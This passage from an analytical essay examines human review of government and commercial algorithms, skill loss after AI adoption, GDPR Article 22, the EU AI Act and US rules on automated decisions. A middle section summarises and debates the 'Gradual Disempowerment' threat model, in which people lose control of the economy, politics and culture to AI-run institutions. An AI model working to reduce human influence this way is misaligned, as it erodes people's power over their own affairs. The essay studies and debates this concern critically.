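Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 40 such policies and argued that people are unable to perform the oversight the policies expect. In his view, the policies also make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency that might have had to repair or abandon its software can keep it by adding a reviewer, and can then blame the reviewer for the software's errors.

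He does not think asking for better review is enough. The Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes an op-ed in which he and a co-author warned against treating even "meaningful" human involvement, a phrase close to some legal tests, as an antidote to harm. He wants agencies to show that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the software, and he would let the public approve or reject the plan.

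The UK's model for requests for advances fits his argument closely. Under that argument, the Department for Work and Pensions would have needed evidence that officials correct the model's known disparities before it cited their final say as a defence. Officials may instead make disparities worse, as the Kentucky judges did.

But evidence suggests that people can sometimes oversee software effectively. Pruss describes research on a tool in Pennsylvania that scores calls about possible child neglect. Used alone, the tool would have led to a larger gap between Black and white children in the share of calls investigated. Call screeners narrowed the gap by looking at each case as a whole and allowing for the tool's limitations.

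Screeners can look at the call itself as well as the score. Reviewers also need time. Green told the Financial Times that human overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review (Hindi 2025, *Green*). A caseworker with 400 minutes for 80 flagged claims has five minutes for each. If it takes 20 minutes to read a claimant's bank statements properly, she can do so for only 20 claims and must take the other 60 on trust. Even if she catches every error in the claims she reads, she will catch only about a quarter of all the errors, unless she can tell in advance which claims to read.

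Reviewers need authority as much as they need time and independent evidence. The company that turned down Mary Louis's application for a flat told her it could not override SafeRent's score, so even a sympathetic employee with time to review her case could not have helped her. Meeting each of these needs costs an organisation money or reduces its control, and many organisations buy software to save money or gain control. Green is therefore probably right that merely requiring a reviewer will often produce a weak one. A well-resourced reviewer may still be useful, and his proposal allows an agency to prove that it has one.

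### Telling review from approval

An agency could directly estimate how seeing the software's output affects operators' decisions by hiding it in a random sample of cases and comparing the decisions with those in similar cases where operators saw it. A cheaper method is to have operators record a provisional decision before they see the output. This shows which decisions changed, but people who have committed to an answer may be less willing than usual to change it.

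The effect alone cannot distinguish good review from bad, because an operator might change her mind only when the software is right. Override rates have the same weakness. If the software makes a yes-or-no recommendation in 200 cases and is wrong in 20, two reviewers who each override it 20 times have the same override rate, even if one catches more of the errors than the other.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
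|---|---|---|
| Overrides when the software was right (180 cases) | 18 | 8 |
| Overrides when the software was wrong (20 cases) | 2 | 12 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 36 | 16 |

One reviewer overrides 10% of the software's recommendations whether they are right or wrong and nearly doubles the number of mistakes, while another reduces it. To tell them apart, the agency needs to compare their decisions with a reliable answer for each case. Specialists could provide these answers by judging a random sample without seeing the software's output or the reviewer's decision. The agency can also insert test cases with known errors and count how many of the errors reviewers catch, as long as the results never reach a real claimant.

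These figures need to be broken down by group, because a reviewer may correct the software's mistakes for white applicants but not for Black applicants. Records of how long reviewers spend on a case and which documents they open are easier to collect. A median of 40 seconds on a 60-page file would be strong evidence that reviewers aren't reading it, but a reviewer can also spend a long time on a case and still accept the software's recommendation without questioning it.

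The agency should also track what happens to reviewers who disagree with the AI. It can check how often managers reverse their overrides, whether an override requires a written justification that an approval does not, and whether people who override frequently get worse performance ratings. If disagreeing takes a page of writing and agreeing takes one click, caseworkers will quickly learn that their employer prefers them to agree.

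## What repeated adoption does to skills, alternatives and public leverage

A caseworker can correct software only while she still knows how to do the job without it. Each decision to adopt AI can be harder to reverse than it looks, even though the agency usually keeps the right to switch the software off. While the software is in use, staff may lose practice, and the agency may close its phone line or keep its records in a form that suits one vendor's product. Returning to the old process can then take far more money and work than keeping it would have.

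Some evidence suggests that this already happens inside organisations. That evidence cannot settle whether people could lose their influence over society as a whole through the same process, which remains a forecast.

### Losing practice

The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for precancerous growths called adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI that detects such growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the next three months, the rate was 22.4% in the colonoscopies they did without the AI. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

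A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but after they stopped using it they were not clearly better than before they had it.

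The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A moderate fall in the odds of finding a growth would fit both, though they counted different growths. The Polish results are compatible with a fall as small as 11%, and the Norwegian results for experienced doctors with a fall as large as 24%. The Polish doctors also had the AI on some days and not others, according to Scientific American, while the Norwegians had stopped using it and may have readjusted to working without it.

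People may also try less hard after using AI. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* reports experiments by Liu and colleagues on maths and reading problems. Once the researchers took the AI away, people who had used it solved fewer problems and skipped more than a control group. This short-term effect on persistence may not last.

New staff may never learn the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports randomised experiments in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites this work among studies documenting that AI can erode skills or keep people from acquiring them.

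Employers have a reason to let workers' skills decline. *Managing the Human Fallback* points out that involving a worker who does worse than the AI lowers output now, even though it builds her skill. Suppose software gets 95% of benefit claims right and a trainee gets 85%. Giving her 200 claims to practise on adds about 20 mistakes, but helps prepare her to take over if the software fails. Unless a colleague checks her work, those mistakes affect claimants.

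### How a discount can become a dependence

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, built a mathematical model of how skill loss makes adoption hard to undo. Each person works either alone or with AI. Work done alone is worth the person's skill, *s*, which lies between 0 and 1, and work done with AI is worth *b* whoever does it. Skill fades with reliance on AI and returns with practice. Someone who starts with no skill and works alone for a time *t* reaches

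*s* = 1 − *e*^(−*λt*),

where *λ* is the speed of learning. People tend to copy peers whose work is worth more.

In the model, *b* is the value of an AI user's work when the work of an expert working alone is worth 1. A population of experts takes up AI only if *b* is above 1. Once everyone relies on AI, however, *b* has to fall well below 1 before working alone can spread again, because anyone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill. With one set of values in the model, it has to fall below about 0.32. With those values and a *b* of 0.6, a population of experts would keep working alone, but a population of AI users would keep using AI even though their work is worth less than the experts'.

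A period of low prices can move people from one state to the other. Suppose a discount raises *b* from 0.6 to 1.1 for long enough that everyone adopts AI and loses their skill. After the discount ends, if *λ* is 0.2 per quarter, a person who gives up AI needs about 14 months of practice to match the AI's performance again, and may well switch back before then. Lambiotte also found that the threshold for return depends on how quickly people relearn a skill, not on how quickly they lose it, which suggests that retraining is the better remedy.

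*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) likewise found that skill loss can make widespread AI use hard to reverse. In that model, making AI's output more diverse can make reversal harder still, presumably because sameness is one of the drawbacks that would otherwise lead people to go back to working without AI.

These models are a reason to be careful with offers like the $1 chatbots for US agencies, but they contain no data from real workplaces. The people in Lambiotte's model copy each other without looking ahead, whereas an agency's managers can foresee the problem and pay for training if they have the budget.

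### Staff, records, offices and vendors

Automation can eliminate both a job and the skills it needs. Once the Dutch student grants department no longer relied on case managers, returning to individual judgement would have meant recruiting and training people for work that hardly anyone there still did. AI is plausibly having the same effect elsewhere now, but that remains conjecture.

Records can lose information too. An official who phones a student may learn things that no form asks about. If an agency stops collecting such details because its software cannot use them, a caseworker who later takes over will not find them in the file. This is also an inference from how such systems work, not a measured effect.

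Applicants for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant can still apply only online while the government's appeal is pending. This is imperfect evidence that repeated adoption removes alternatives, because the grant was electronic from the start.

An office can close even if no one objects to keeping it open. If it costs $1 million a year and 50,000 people each visit once a year, each visit costs $20. If 90% of them move online, each remaining visit costs $200, and a manager looking for savings will notice. Everyone who moved did so freely, but together they made it harder to keep the office open for the people who could not.

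Changing vendors involves a similar calculation. Suppose a rival's software would be $100,000 a year cheaper over a five-year contract, but moving the records and retraining staff would cost $600,000. The agency would lose money by switching, and its current vendor can charge up to $120,000 a year more than the rival before switching saves money. Economists have long recognised this kind of lock-in, but estimates of switching costs for AI systems are still mostly guesswork.

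Some institutions have withdrawn automated systems. Michigan ended its fully automated fraud findings after about two years, Australia stopped Robodebt after four, and Amsterdam dropped its welfare model after a pilot. These cases show that an agency can abandon one system, but they don't show whether it could go back to doing most of its work by hand.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

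Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this concern to society as a whole. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's labour, taxes and cooperation.
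3. AI can increasingly replace that participation, and competition rewards institutions that replace it.
4. An institution that needs people less has less reason to serve them, and their votes and purchases also carry less weight.
5. Losses of influence in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another.
6. If this goes far enough, people permanently lose the power to shape what happens to them, and perhaps even to secure what they need to live.

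No AI has to seek power for this to happen. It is enough that many institutions each do what pays.

School spending illustrates why a government serves people it needs. Suppose educating a child costs $10,000 and raises her lifetime earnings by $50,000, of which the state collects 30% in tax. The state gains $5,000, so even a government that didn't care about children would have a reason to pay. If AI takes over so much work that schooling adds only $20,000 to her earnings, the state collects $6,000 and loses $4,000. It will then fund schooling only if voters insist or its leaders think it right.

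People who lose influence in one area can then lose it in others. Companies that need few workers could use their profits to lobby for lower taxes, which would leave the state with less money to support people who had lost their wages. Those people would have less to spend, so companies would give less weight to what they want. Meanwhile, AI-generated media could persuade people that these changes were natural.

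*Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It cites the effects of social media algorithms on politics, which are a precedent for AI shaping opinion but hardly for people losing control of an economy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people would compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before competing with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output reflects human values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want while humans are still doing some of it.

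### Do institutions serve only the people they need?

Most pensioners no longer work, yet democracies pay them large sums, surely in part because they vote. But workers' taxes fund much of that spending, so pensioners do not show how a state would behave if it needed hardly anyone's labour.

Benefit claimants are a harder test because many already have little economic leverage. Courts in Australia, Michigan and South Africa ruled in their favour, which suggests that legal rights can bind an institution that does not need the people it serves. However, redress took years in Australia and Michigan, and South African claimants are still waiting. The mistreatment of claimants partly supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but the eventual redress counts against it.

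The historical evidence is also mixed. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil or other resources, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so tend to be less accountable to them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established rights may outlast the conditions that helped create them. Norway still needs its workers, though, so it is only loosely comparable to an automated economy.

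The essay *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* disputes the premise that institutions serve people fairly well. It cites research by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page on 1,779 US policy issues between 1981 and 2002, which found that majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. A footnote in *Gradual Disempowerment* partly anticipates this objection by noting that the paper does not claim current systems are just, only that AI threatens whatever alignment with human interests they have. That answer is reasonable, but if ordinary Americans had so little influence while the economy depended on their work, being needed may protect people less than *Gradual Disempowerment* assumes.

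Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political movements against AI. He is right that people resist. Public opposition got the most controversial features of Pennsylvania's sentencing tool removed before judges used it. But some forms of resistance, especially strikes, work because employers need the workers involved. If AI could do their jobs, those workers would have to rely on votes, lawsuits and protest.

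### Everyone, or everyone except a few?

Critics who accept much of the argument often doubt its conclusion. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a few people would remain very powerful even if AI replaced all paid work. People would lose their wages, but the income would go to the human owners of the companies and machines. Those owners would still decide what to buy, and governments could tax them or the AI systems. Assuming AI does what people intend, the post considers it about ten times less likely that all humans lose power than that power becomes extremely concentrated or misaligned AI causes a catastrophe.

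Someone with no savings loses her influence whether or not a few owners keep theirs. As a remedy, the post suggests that the state could tax AI, give everyone money to invest, and let them spend only the returns. Voters would need to get such a law passed while they still had enough influence to do so.

The post also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond later, with better evidence and more capable AI. This argument is less convincing if skills and alternatives disappear in the meantime, because the response may depend on them.

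In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic argued that people whose AI faithfully served their interests would ask it whether a change would disempower them, and avoid the change if it would. One of the paper's authors called this a good objection that the paper had not directly addressed. He worried that competition would remain hard to escape even with good advice. He wrote that "we might be fine" if coordination is easy, but that otherwise people might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

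Another reply was that leaders have limited control even now. On this view, chief executives and prime ministers often serve the institutions they appear to run, and AI built for those institutions would do the same. The critic answered that powerful people would be too self-interested to give up their power. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether organisations can drift away from the interests of the people in charge, and neither side offered a decisive test.

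AI that works for ordinary people could strengthen their position, but only where institutions have to consider what they say. An assistant that monitored a Michigan claimant's online account could have alerted her to the questionnaire from MiDAS and drafted a reply. It could not have helped much with a South African appeal, which did not allow new evidence.

Losing power may not always be harmful. Commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett noted that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. But aristocrats lost power largely to other people, who shared most of their basic needs, and there is no guarantee that institutions run by AI would share those needs.

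### Attempts to measure it

Counting how many people use AI cannot by itself show whether they are losing skills or power. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* observes that having AI write all her code may make someone more capable, and suggests combining adoption figures with interviews and other evidence. The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators from the economy, culture and other areas, which are hard to interpret for the same reason. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a combined measure of how power is shared among those who build AI, those who govern it and those it affects.

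In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) state that no widely accepted measures exist. They propose looking at decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. On a panel of three officials that decides by majority, any two can settle a case. If an AI system takes one seat, only one of the three possible pairs is entirely human. If AI systems take two seats, they can settle a case without the remaining official, who needs at least one of their votes to win.

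This measure would detect a formal transfer of power well before anything went visibly wrong. It would be less useful when an official keeps her vote but approves whatever the software recommends, because her formal power is unchanged. Moon and Boudreaux count AI's control over which options reach people as a separate way of losing influence, but measuring that requires evidence about how decisions are actually made.

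They also recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. A benefits agency could do this once a year by having caseworkers process a sample of claims without the software. If 50 caseworkers completed 2,000 claims in a week and the agency received 10,000 a week, it would need 250 caseworkers to process them all without the software. The error rate in the sample would indicate how much training they needed first.

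## Consent, notice and refusal in law

Few laws require a benefits agency to process a claim by hand when the claimant objects to its software, even if the agency is still able to do so. The best-known legal limit on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

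This right applies only when software alone makes a decision and that decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. Stopping a benefit is a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. A poor film recommendation would not count.

Article 22 works as a ban on automated decisions even for people who never object, but it has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can have a human step in, give their side and contest the result. Article 22 therefore often lets people appeal to a human after an automated decision, but doesn't let them refuse automation beforehand.

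The consent exception is hard to use. In *The European Union general data protection regulation*, Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) explain that the drafters distrusted take-it-or-leave-it consent and set a standard comparable to consent to medical treatment. Many of the GDPR's rules still apply after someone has consented. In the preamble, the drafters also warned against relying on consent where one side is much more powerful, particularly where that side is a public authority. A benefits agency could therefore rarely justify automation on the basis of consent that claimants were required to give.

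### A loan refusal, with and without a clerk

*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes a customer who applies for a loan on a bank's website and is automatically refused without seeing why. Suppose she asked for €8,000, and the bank's own model gave her a score of 40, below the cut-off of 50.

If no clerk is involved, Article 22 applies and the bank needs an exception. It would probably argue that automation was necessary for the contract, but it would have to show more than that software is cheaper than staff. If it relied on her explicit consent instead, she would have to be genuinely free to refuse. Under either exception, she could ask an employee to review the decision.

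If the bank has a clerk sign each refusal only as a formality, the signature does not count as human involvement under guidance from EU data protection regulators. For the review to count, the clerk must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant information.

| Who handles the refusal | Solely automated? | Can she demand human review under Article 22? |
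|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Yes | Yes |
| A clerk who signs 200 refusals a day unread | Yes | Yes, if she can prove it |
| A clerk who reads her file and sometimes lends to people who score below 50 | No | No |

The customer gets the same letter in the last two cases, so she cannot tell which rights she has. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), an earlier study for the Council of Europe, pointed out that partly automated decisions carry many of the same risks of discrimination as fully automated ones, partly because of automation bias. A bank can therefore avoid Article 22 by employing a reviewer who is conscientious but still defers to the score too often.

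### When a credit score is the decision

In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, called the weights a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's credit score if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The judges reasoned that otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker and the bank would not know how the score worked. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost every case where the applicant's score was low.

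Suppose the score of 40 in the €8,000 loan example had come from an outside agency. Article 22 could then apply to the agency's score, even if a clerk at the bank signed the refusal. It remains uncertain how strongly a lender has to rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. A clerk who refuses 97 of every 100 low scorers may be following the score, or she may be finding the same problems in their bank statements.

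The ruling could also affect firms that sell hiring software. In California, Workday argued that it made none of the hiring decisions, a defence similar to SCHUFA's. But SCHUFA keeps its own files on people and scores them for many lenders, while a hiring vendor usually processes applications on each employer's instructions. A European court might therefore hold the employer responsible for an applicant's grade.

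### What explanation the person can get

In a second case, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and Dun & Bradstreet and the customer disagreed about what that required.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the firm had to explain, in a way the customer could understand, how it had used personal data to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the outcome might be sufficient.

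Suppose a firm gives every customer 500 points, adds 20 for each year at the same address and subtracts 60 for each missed payment. The cut-off is 520. A customer with two years at her address and one missed payment scores 480. The firm could tell her that she would have scored 540, and passed, without the missed payment. If she never missed one, she knows which record to challenge. A learned model with hundreds of inputs is harder to explain this way, because many changes could have changed the result, and the firm chooses which to mention.

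A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see. National law cannot exempt all trade secrets from disclosure in advance. This is a sensible compromise, although someone refused a €10 phone contract may not think it worth going to court.

### Plans to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from a ban with exceptions into a rule that permits automated decisions under certain conditions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, both criticised the change. Under the proposal, a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would make it much easier for the bank in the loan example to justify its automated decision.

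An early compromise draft among member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU, which represents those states, agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and that anything could still change before the two sides agree. Until then, Article 22 stays as it is. The Council also wants to let companies use personal data to develop and run AI without consent if they have a legitimate interest in doing so.

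### Newer laws

Several newer laws give people more information than refusal rights.

| Law | Main date | Who must be told | Who may refuse | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses | People whom a high-risk system helps to judge; workers and their representatives before an employer uses one | Nobody, under this law | Not applicable; people can ask for an explanation after some decisions |
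| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | In force since February 2026 | People subject to significant, solely automated decisions | No general right to refuse in advance | Not applicable; people can contest the result and get human intervention |
| California's privacy rules | January 1, 2027 | People about whom a covered business makes significant decisions with software that replaces human judgement | The same people, with large exceptions | The business uses another process and may not retaliate |
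| Colorado's 2026 law | January 1, 2027 | People for whom software materially influences a decision about, for example, a job, loan or home | Nobody, under this law | Not applicable; people can correct data and seek human review after a bad result |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets most of its duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that AI used to evaluate people's creditworthiness is also high-risk. Under *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, organisations that use these systems must tell people when they are subject to AI-assisted decisions, and employers must inform workers and their representatives. According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the notice should describe the system's purpose and the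 type of decisions it makes, and mention the right to an explanation.

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out that right. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, it covers decisions that a person makes based on the AI's output. The customer whose clerk read her file could therefore ask for an explanation under Article 86, even though she would have no claim under Article 22.

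AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has questioned how much the new right adds if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation. The new right probably adds little for fully automated decisions, particularly since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. It adds more for decision support, which is how most of the employers and agencies in earlier sections describe their software.

Few people can use these rights yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the main rules for most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendment kept the original date for Article 86 but postponed the high-risk classification that the right depends on, so an applicant who asks for an explanation under the AI Act today has a weak claim.

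Many high-risk systems may remain exempt from the Act after 2027. When a vendor puts one on the market before the deadline, the Act will apply to the vendor and its customers only if the design later changes significantly. An employer could buy an unchanged screening tool in 2029 and owe applicants neither notice nor an explanation under the Act if the vendor sold the first copy in November 2027. Frequent software updates may limit this exemption, but vendors will have a reason to describe them as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

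Some transparency duties started on time. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), rules for products that talk to users, generate content or assess people's emotions or biometrics have applied since August 2, 2026, whether or not the product is high-risk. An applicant interviewed by a chatbot should therefore learn that it is a chatbot, but she might not learn that another program graded her answers.

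Enforcement is also uneven. When the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* was published online, only a few EU member states had told the European Commission which national body would be their contact point.

### Britain's change of default

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22, which restricted significant decisions made by software alone. An organisation may now make such decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions, but it must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and give them a way to contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

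For the woman refused a loan, the new rules change little in practice if the bank would have met one of the old exceptions. If not, the bank can now automate a decision that Article 22 would have prohibited. The new rules define a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a bank should not be able to avoid the safeguards by having a clerk sign files without reading them.

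She may also be able to use an older, general right to object when a company relies on its own interests as the legal basis for using her data. If she objects, the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The GDPR contains the same right, and in both places the company is the first to judge whether its grounds are compelling.

### California, Colorado and Washington

California comes closest to a right to refuse. Before a covered business uses software to replace human judgement in a significant decision, it must explain what the software does, how to opt out and how it will handle the decision for people who do. Significant decisions include those about jobs, pay, housing, education, healthcare and loans. The rules cover larger businesses and some that trade heavily in personal data, but not public agencies, so they don't protect people claiming government benefits.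 They also offer little protection to many loan applicants, because the underlying law exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

A business need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. An employer can also refuse opt-outs if it uses the software only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and ensures that the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The rules on automated decisions do not apply if a recruiter understands the software's grade, has the authority to reject it and considers other relevant information. A jobseeker graded by a tool like Candidate Skills Match may therefore have no right to refuse the grading.

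These exceptions reasonably reward employers for testing their software or providing a competent reviewer, either of which may help an applicant more than an opt-out would. But the employer decides whether it qualifies for one, and the applicant has little evidence to dispute that decision.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed its start to June 2026, and replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026. The new law focuses on notice, explanation, correction and human review. A separate Colorado privacy law lets consumers opt out of some profiling but does not cover job applicants.

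The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's law, created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's original law. An executive order cannot override a state law, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, but the threat of litigation gives state legislators a reason to write weaker laws.

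Americans who are refused credit have an older protection that applies whether or not the lender used AI. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must give them the main reasons for the refusal or tell them how to get those reasons. Job applicants have no general right to be told why they were rejected.

### Why a right to refuse often achieves little

People cannot refuse software they do not know about. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes a complaint that employers had used Facebook's tools to show job adverts only to men. A lawyer for the excluded jobseekers said it was hard to find plaintiffs, because "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." Notice at the application stage would not have helped anyone who never saw the vacancy. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right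 to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge an algorithm's decision if they cannot see why the algorithm produced it.

Those who do know may be afraid to refuse. A recruiter might suspect that an applicant who opts out expects a low grade from the software. Applicants who expect a decent grade then have a reason to accept it, which makes the remaining refusers look worse. Economists call this unravelling. A ban on retaliation can stop an employer from openly rejecting people for opting out, but it can do little about a recruiter's private suspicion.

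The alternative may also be slower. Suppose an employer has 20 interview places, and software fills 16 of them within two days. If a recruiter doesn't reach the opt-out applications until day twelve, only four places are left. A benefits claimant with no savings faces a worse choice, because she may need a quick payment more than a careful assessment.

An employer could remove much of this disadvantage by holding back a fair share of the interview places until it had considered both groups. It could also have the recruiter assess some randomly chosen applicants who had accepted the software. The recruiter then could not tell who had refused, and the employer could compare the two processes. This would take staff time, and none of the laws described here requires it.

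Even a well-designed opt-out leaves the system running for everyone else. For example, an employer might receive 10,000 applications a year and use software that wrongly rejects 5% of them, or 500. If 30% of applicants read the notice and a tenth of those opt out, 300 people avoid the software, but it still wrongly rejects about 485 of the other 9,700. If the software costs $20,000 a year and saves $4 per application, more than half of all applicants would have to refuse before the employer lost money on it. Applicants acting separately will not reach that number, though a union or campaign group might organize enough refusals to do so.

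### Does the public need to consent?

The best argument against making consent the test is that nobody individually consents to income tax or to the police, and it would be strange to hold a benefits agency's software to a stricter standard. A right to refuse would also defeat the purpose of some systems. If 300 of 10,000 claimants are cheating and fraud checks are optional, those 300 will be the first to opt out, and the agency will spend its time checking honest people.

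Applying does not show that claimants consent either, because a claimant who needs the money for rent has little choice. The philosopher David Hume made a similar argument in 1748, when he mocked the idea that a poor man consents to his government by staying in the country. He compared it to saying that someone carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

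On this view, the right tests are whether an elected legislature authorised the system, whether the agency hears people before it harms them, and whether voters can change the rules. Article 22 partly reflects this view by treating legal authorisation as an exception separate from consent. At work, a union or works council can provide some collective control over the rules.

The reply is that these tests justify only systems the public can see and contest. A taxpayer can look up the rate, check the calculation on her bill and appeal. Police generally have to tell people why they are arresting them, and a court can examine the reason. An agency that relies on an undisclosed score is asking for the same authority as the tax office without accepting the scrutiny that makes taxation tolerable.

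The benefit scandals support this reply. Robodebt was unlawful, but its victims could not easily check their debts, and South African claimants could not bring new evidence to an appeal. The Dutch childcare affair is a bigger problem for the view that lawful authority is enough, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. Voters are also an imperfect safeguard, because a majority can easily approve a burden that falls on other people. Most Americans in Pew's 2025 survey accepted AI searches for benefit fraud, but many of them will never have a claim checked.

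Agencies can fairly object that complete openness would help cheats. If a government announced that it never checked claims under €500, people could file false claims just below that amount. But it could still publish what a system is for, which data it uses and how often it wrongly flags each group, and disclose the exact cut-offs only to a court or inspector. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling takes a similar approach to trade secrets.

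The comparison with taxation is much weaker for private companies. No legislature chose the software that grades job applicants or tenants, and failing to prohibit it is not the same as authorising it the way a tax law authorises a tax. Employees may have a union to negotiate for them, but applicants usually have neither a union nor a vote in the company's decisions. The case for giving applicants a usable alternative is therefore stronger than the case for letting claimants opt out of a fraud check.

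## Making institutions answer for automated decisions

An institution that does not need a person's consent to make a decision about her can still be accountable to her for it. Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. It is hard to say who has that duty for an automated decision, because several parties usually contribute to it.

### One refusal, four defences

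In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for housing benefit. A vendor's model gives her application a fraud score of 74 out of 100, mainly because it has confused her with another tenant of the same name. The agency set its cut-off at 70, so the software flags the application. Her caseworker, who has five minutes for each flagged application, misses the mix-up and refuses the benefit.

| Party | Part in the refusal | Likely defence | Records that would test the defence |
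|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Built a model that confused two tenants | The agency makes the decisions | Model version, the data it matched, known error rates |
| Officials who bought the model | Accepted it and chose the cut-off | The vendor said it was accurate | Test results, reasons for the cut-off, who approved it |
| Manager | Allowed five minutes a claim | Staff could have taken longer | Workload targets, what happened to staff who missed them |
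| Caseworker | Accepted the flag | The screen warned of fraud and there was no time to check | What the screen showed, which documents she opened, her reasons |

All four defences are partly true. A better matching method, a cut-off of 75, twenty minutes with the file or a more sceptical caseworker would each have prevented the refusal. If the vendor has replaced the model and the agency kept only the refusal letter, nobody can show that the software mixed up two people, and each party can safely blame another.

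The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. He thought each official should answer for what she contributed and could have foreseen, and he rejected the easy solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. In the housing case, his approach means asking the manager about the five minutes and the vendor about the matching.

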